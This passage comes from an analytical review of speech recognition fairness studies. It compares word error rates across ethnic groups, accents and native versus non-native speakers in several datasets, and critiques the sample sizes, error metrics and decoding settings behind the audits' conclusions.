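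With the largest encoder and no layers removed, the WER was 27.2% for Black speakers, 20.6% for white speakers and 13.7% for Asian speakers. These rates are high, probably because the researchers trained the connection between the two parts on only 100 hours of Common Voice. After they removed eight layers, the WER rose to 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers, and the gap between the two groups grew from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

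The researchers put more emphasis on a smaller change. Removing the first two layers lowered the overall WER from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised it for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. They report p = 0.009 for the increase, but they resampled recordings rather than speakers and trained each version only once, so this 0.9-point change is much less certain than the later ones.

| Conclusion from the 2024 results | After the other analyses |
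|---|---|
| Black speakers have the highest WER | Holds in the regression and for every model in the three 2026 studies. The only exception is the raw result for one of Meta's models, which may contain a mistake. |
| Men have about twice the WER of women | Men do worse in raw comparisons, but ethnicity explains most of the gap. The rest may concern only Black men. |
| Native speakers have a higher WER than non-native speakers | Does not hold once Black native speakers form a separate group. |
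| People aged 31 to 45 have the highest WER | Disappears among otherwise similar speakers, and changes with the model and the handling of long recordings. |
| People with middle incomes have the highest WER | Common in raw comparisons, but income has no significant effect among otherwise similar speakers. |

The size of the gap between Black and white speakers is much less certain than its direction. The ratio of their WERs ranges from 1.1 to 3.8, depending on the model and probably on what happened to a few long recordings. The order of the groups other than Black speakers also varies. White speakers had the lowest WER in some tests and the second-highest in others.

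It is also unclear which varieties of English explain the result. Veliche and colleagues connect it with earlier research on African American English, but Fair-Speech has no accent label. Some commands by Black speakers in the previews, such as "hey facebook loud my phone now", read more like West African English than American English. Black people who grew up speaking English in Nigeria or Ghana would truthfully tick "Black" and give English as their first language. If many of the 180 speakers grew up there, more recordings of African American English might do little to close this gap. A few written commands are not enough to settle the question, but listeners who know both kinds of English could label a few hundred of the recordings.

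## How accent gaps change with the grouping and the dataset

Every analysis of Fair-Speech found more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, but the accent with the highest word error rate (WER) varies between audits. In some it is Indian, though in one comparison speakers who called themselves South Asian had the fewest errors of any group. In others it is Vietnamese, Korean or Irish.

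### Six accents in Common Voice

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* also tested its nine models on the test portion of Common Voice 24, about 16,400 clips. It compared the six accent labels with at least 50 clips: United States (1,193), India (511), England (381), Canada (99), Australia (98) and "African" (51). On the Common Voice menu, the "African" label means Southern Africa. Together, the six groups make up only 14% of the test portion. The table leaves out England, whose WER was close to that of the United States.

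| Model | US | Canada | Australia | Southern Africa | India | Max/min ratio | India ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 16.4% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 23.3% | 25.2% | 2.13 | 1.54 |
| Whisper small | 11.5% | 6.3% | 8.0% | 20.3% | 17.6% | 3.23 | 1.53 |
| Whisper medium | 8.8% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 3.15 | 1.50 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.5% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 5.34 | 2.55 |
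| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 7.5% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 9.6% | 11.1% | 2.72 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 1.82 | 1.35 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 8.3% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 3.30 | 1.24 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 10.6% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 3.74 | 1.21 |

The Indian and Southern African groups had the two highest WERs with every model. The Indian group's WER was higher with five of the nine models and the Southern African group's with the other four, but 51 clips are too few to rank the two. With seven models, the 95% interval for Southern African clips includes the US average.

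The lowest WER always belonged to Canada or Australia, so every max/min ratio depends on a group with fewer than 100 clips. This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, which is that in models that compress audio before passing it to a large language model, strong compression widens accent gaps. Among three models of similar size, the max/min ratio rises from 1.82 with low compression (Qwen3-ASR 1.7B) to 2.00 with medium (Canary-Qwen) and 3.30 with high (Granite-Speech 2B). Dividing the Indian group's WER by that of the much larger US group instead gives 1.35, 1.23 and 1.24, so the ratio no longer rises with compression.

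Granite-Speech 2B has a high max/min ratio largely because it did so well on the 99 Canadian clips. Judging by the published insertion rates, it inserted about 3 words that nobody said in those clips, while Qwen3-ASR 1.7B inserted about 17. That difference of about 14 words accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two models' Canadian WERs.

A result for the larger groups is more informative. When the researchers added noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's word error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% for US accents. The gap roughly doubled, from 2.0 to 3.9 points, so an audit on clean recordings may understate the gap in noisy places.

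### Words nobody said

Whisper large-v3 did worse on Indian accents than Whisper small, which has about a sixth as many parameters. Splitting the WER into substitutions, deletions and insertions shows why.

| Model | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | WER, Indian accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 12.9% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 17.6% |
| Whisper medium | 10.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 13.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.3% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 19.0% |

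The largest model mistook the fewest words for others, but it inserted 495 words into clips that contained 5,154. The researchers class 43% of the insertions as repetition, 48% as function words such as "the" and 9% as invented content. In one clip, the model replaced a sentence about someone called Boyd with "the 1st day of" over and over. In another, it changed "grow sea monkeys" to "go and see what happens".

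The paper calls this problem specific to Indian accents, but most of the 495 words could come from one clip. The researchers let Whisper write up to 440 tokens (words or parts of words) per clip, so it could insert several hundred words if it got stuck repeating itself on a single clip. This would explain the very wide confidence interval for Indian accents, because bootstrap samples without that clip would have a WER near 10%, while samples that included it several times would have a very high one.

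If large-v3 had Whisper medium's insertion rate, its WER for Indian accents would be 10.9%, or 1.46 times its US rate. That ratio is about the same as for the two smaller Whisper models. Loops can also affect other accents. When the researchers inserted a silence three-quarters as long as each clip, large-v3's insertion rate fell from 9.6% to 2.6% for Indian accents and rose from 0.8% to 22.1% for English accents. To find out whether Indian speakers trigger more loops, an auditor would need to count the clips and speakers affected rather than the inserted words.

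Decoding settings may matter as well. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, ran Whisper large-v3 on Dutch recordings of up to 19 minutes. The model's WER exceeded 100% when they allowed no randomness in its choice of words, but not with OpenAI's original settings, which let it try again with more randomness. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* also allowed no randomness, so some of the loops it reports might not occur with the original settings.

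### How many speakers are behind 511 clips?

The researchers report no speaker counts for Common Voice, and they bootstrapped by resampling clips. The Indian group would have 511 speakers if each contributed one clip, but only about 64 if they averaged eight clips each, as in the early German test set. At that average, the Southern African group would have six speakers, few enough that one person's bad microphone could make Southern African English look like the hardest accent to recognise.

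An older study provides the missing speaker count for a larger part of Common Voice. In *English Accent Accuracy Analysis in a State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Recognition System*, Cámbara, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2021) used 34,000 clips from 1,068 speakers labelled Indian and 171,000 clips from 3,747 speakers labelled US. They found WERs up to 10 points higher for accents far from American and British English, such as Asian ones. If speakers' WERs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between Indian and US speakers is only about 0.5 points.

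They tested a model trained on audiobooks from LibriVox, a volunteer project. A list of LibriVox readers by accent included 48 people from the United States and Canada but only one or two from countries such as India and the Philippines. A lack of training data for those accents is therefore a plausible cause of the gap in 2021. The newest models have much smaller Indian gaps, 1 to 4 points above the US rate. Broader training data could explain this, but so could other differences between the models.

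### Sixteen systems and the worst accent

*Connecting the Dots* asks whether such gaps shrink as new systems appear. The researchers ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on recordings that the developers had not used as benchmarks. These came from four collections, which the researchers divided into eight datasets by what the speakers read or described. For each dataset, they calculated

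gap = WER of the worst accent − WER of the standard accent

The worst accent is the one with the highest word error rate (WER) averaged over all systems. The standard accent is mainstream US English, or southern British English in the collection from the British Isles. Most of the other accent labels are speakers' first languages.

| Recordings | Sample | Worst accent |
|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, reading | 4 speakers per first language | Vietnamese |
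| L2-ARCTIC, describing pictures | Up to 4 speakers per first language | Korean |
| Speech Accent Archive, reading | At least 20 speakers per first language | Korean |
| OpenSLR83 (British Isles), reading | 100 clips per region, 50 for Ireland | Irish |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | About 5 speakers per first language | Vietnamese |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | About 5 speakers per first language | Cantonese |
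| ALLSSTAR, two lists of short sentences | About 5 speakers per first language | Nkore, a Ugandan language |

Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*. The gap was significantly smaller for newer systems in only two datasets, the L2-ARCTIC readings (a rank correlation of −0.60 with release date) and OpenSLR83 (−0.75). But in OpenSLR83, the newest system's gap had returned to the four-year average.

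The paper's conclusion that the gap is "not reliably declining" is fair, but the study could easily have missed a moderate decline, because with 16 systems a rank correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to be statistically significant.

Always taking the worst accent also inflates the gap when groups are small, much as it inflates the max/min ratio. If all 21 first-language groups in ALLSSTAR were equally hard to recognise, with five speakers each and a standard deviation of 15 points between speakers, the worst group would typically look about 13 points worse than the average group. Averaging over 16 systems doesn't remove this effect, because all of them transcribe the same few people. The comparison of picture descriptions in L2-ARCTIC is weaker still, because the dataset has no native speakers describing pictures and one of the researchers recorded the description that represents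 standard English.

Ordering systems by release date also mixes different products. The largest deterioration, 65 points for Nkore speakers on one sentence list, is from OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 to Meta's MMS. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, not to replace Whisper, so no Whisper user experienced that change.

Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing Microsoft's Dutch system on the same recordings in June 2024 and July 2025. WER rose in 19 of 20 combinations of speaker group and type of speech. Yet the gap between non-native adults and native teenagers narrowed in three of the four types of speech, so a customer who looked only at the gap would have missed the rise in errors.

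### Native and non-native speakers in other designs

The Dutch study tested 12 systems on people in the Netherlands and Flanders who read aloud or talked to a machine. Zhang and colleagues based their significance tests on each speaker's WER. The largest gap between native and non-native speakers was 41.4 points, compared with 16.1 between age groups and 11.7 between men and women. Regional accents made little difference, except that every system had trouble with older people from the southern edge of the Netherlands.

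Accent alone probably does not explain the 41.4-point gap. Most of the non-native adults were at the two lowest levels of the European scale of language proficiency, so they may have hesitated or misread words. The corpus also has no native adults under retirement age, so Zhang and colleagues compared non-native adults with native teenagers, the group in the Netherlands whose speech was easiest to recognise.

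The label "non-native" also covered speakers with quite different error rates. At similar proficiency levels, non-native speakers in Flanders had word error rates 6 to 15 points lower than those in the Netherlands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in the speakers, the length of their sentences or the content may explain the gap.

Saha and colleagues compare groups only within a dataset. In the Sonos recordings, the phonetic error rate was 6 to 9 points higher for the non-native Latino group than for the American regions, and 3 to 7 points higher for the non-native Asian group. But in EdAcc, the collection of video calls, the self-described South Asian speakers had the lowest error rate of four ethnic groups, 8 to 16 points below the Black speakers, depending on the system. These groups had only 6 to 23 people, however, and ethnicity is a loose guide to accent.

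*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* audited voice assistants using six synthetic voices per accent. The table shows the share of spoken questions each assistant answered correctly, not WERs.

| Accent requested | OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 | Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

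One Google program generated all the voices. The researchers argue that the gap cannot be circular because OpenAI's assistant shows it too. This rules out an explanation based only on how Google's assistant handles Google's voices, but the program could have exaggerated a Mandarin accent, which would make the speech harder for both assistants.

The researchers also checked their method on 60 hours of real conversations. For ten speech models, the gaps measured with synthetic voices correlated at 0.86 with those measured on real speech. This is encouraging, but they did not run the same check on the two assistants. They also regenerated any synthetic recording that a recogniser transcribed with more than 5% errors. Strongly accented recordings probably failed this test more often, so the measured gaps may be too small.

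### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Source of the label | Speech | Sample | Worst accent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* | Speaker's choice from a menu | Read | 51–1,193 clips per accent, speakers not reported | Indian or Southern African | 4–15 points, worst to best |
| Cámbara and colleagues | Speaker's choice from a menu | Read | 22–3,747 speakers per accent | Asian accents | Up to 10 points |
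| *Connecting the Dots* | Mostly first language | Mostly read | About 4 or 5 speakers per accent in six of eight datasets | Vietnamese, Korean, Cantonese, Nkore or Irish | 9–26 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Native or non-native, and region | Read, and spoken to a machine | About 66 hours in total | Non-native | Up to 41 points |
| Saha and colleagues, Sonos data | Region, or origin if non-native | Requests to a music assistant | At most about 130 speakers per group on average | Latino or Asian | 3–9 points of phonetic error |
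| *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* | Accent requested from a speech generator | Synthetic | 6 voices per accent | Mandarin | 5–6 points of accuracy |

The gaps in the last column are not comparable, because the studies use different measures and reference groups. The order of the accents is easier to compare. Four things could explain why the studies disagree.

Differences between systems account for much of the variation in the size of the accent gap, but little of the disagreement about which groups do worst. On the same Common Voice clips, the gap between the best and worst accents ranged from 4 to 15 points across models, but the same two accents had the highest WERs with every model. All 12 Dutch systems likewise made more errors with non-native speakers.

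Progress on one accent also may not carry over to another under the same broad label. Canary-Qwen had a lower WER than all three Whisper models on the Southern African clips in Common Voice, but it did 7 to 10 points worse than older versions of Whisper on Nkore speakers in ALLSSTAR. Grouping these speakers together as "African" would hide that difference, although both groups are so small that a few speakers could have caused it.

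Indian accents can be among the hardest on Common Voice's list and still be easier than many accents missing from it, which explains the most obvious contradiction in the results. Common Voice's menu offers no Vietnamese, Korean or Mandarin accent, so none of these could come out worst in an audit that uses the menu's labels. *Connecting the Dots* had Hindi speakers in six of its eight datasets, and they were never the worst group. The synthetic Indian voices were closer to the American result than the Spanish or Mandarin ones were.

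The text that speakers read can also change which accent is recognised worst. In ALLSSTAR, with the same speakers, labels and systems, it was Vietnamese for *The Little Prince*, Cantonese for the Declaration of Human Rights and Nkore for the short sentences. Perhaps each text contains different sounds that are difficult for particular speakers, but with only five speakers per language, a few misread or badly recorded sentences could have the same effect.

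Small samples are therefore a plausible alternative explanation for any ranking of individual non-native accents, but a much weaker one for the broader gap between native and non-native speakers. That gap appears in both the Dutch tests and the Sonos data, which average errors by speaker, and across two languages and many systems. Error rates usually differ much less between regional accents of native speakers. The 9-point Irish gap in OpenSLR83 is an exception, but it is based on 50 clips, all by men, while the other regions had equal numbers of clips by men and women.

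None of these studies can fully separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the speakers, because each new set of labels was applied to different people. EdAcc would allow a direct test because it records how speakers describe their accent, first language and ethnicity. An auditor could transcribe the calls once and group the same errors in each of these ways. Any change in the size of the gap, or in which group has the highest error rate, would then come from the labels. EdAcc is too small to rank dozens of accents, but it could show how much of the disagreement disappears when the speakers, recordings and software stay the same.
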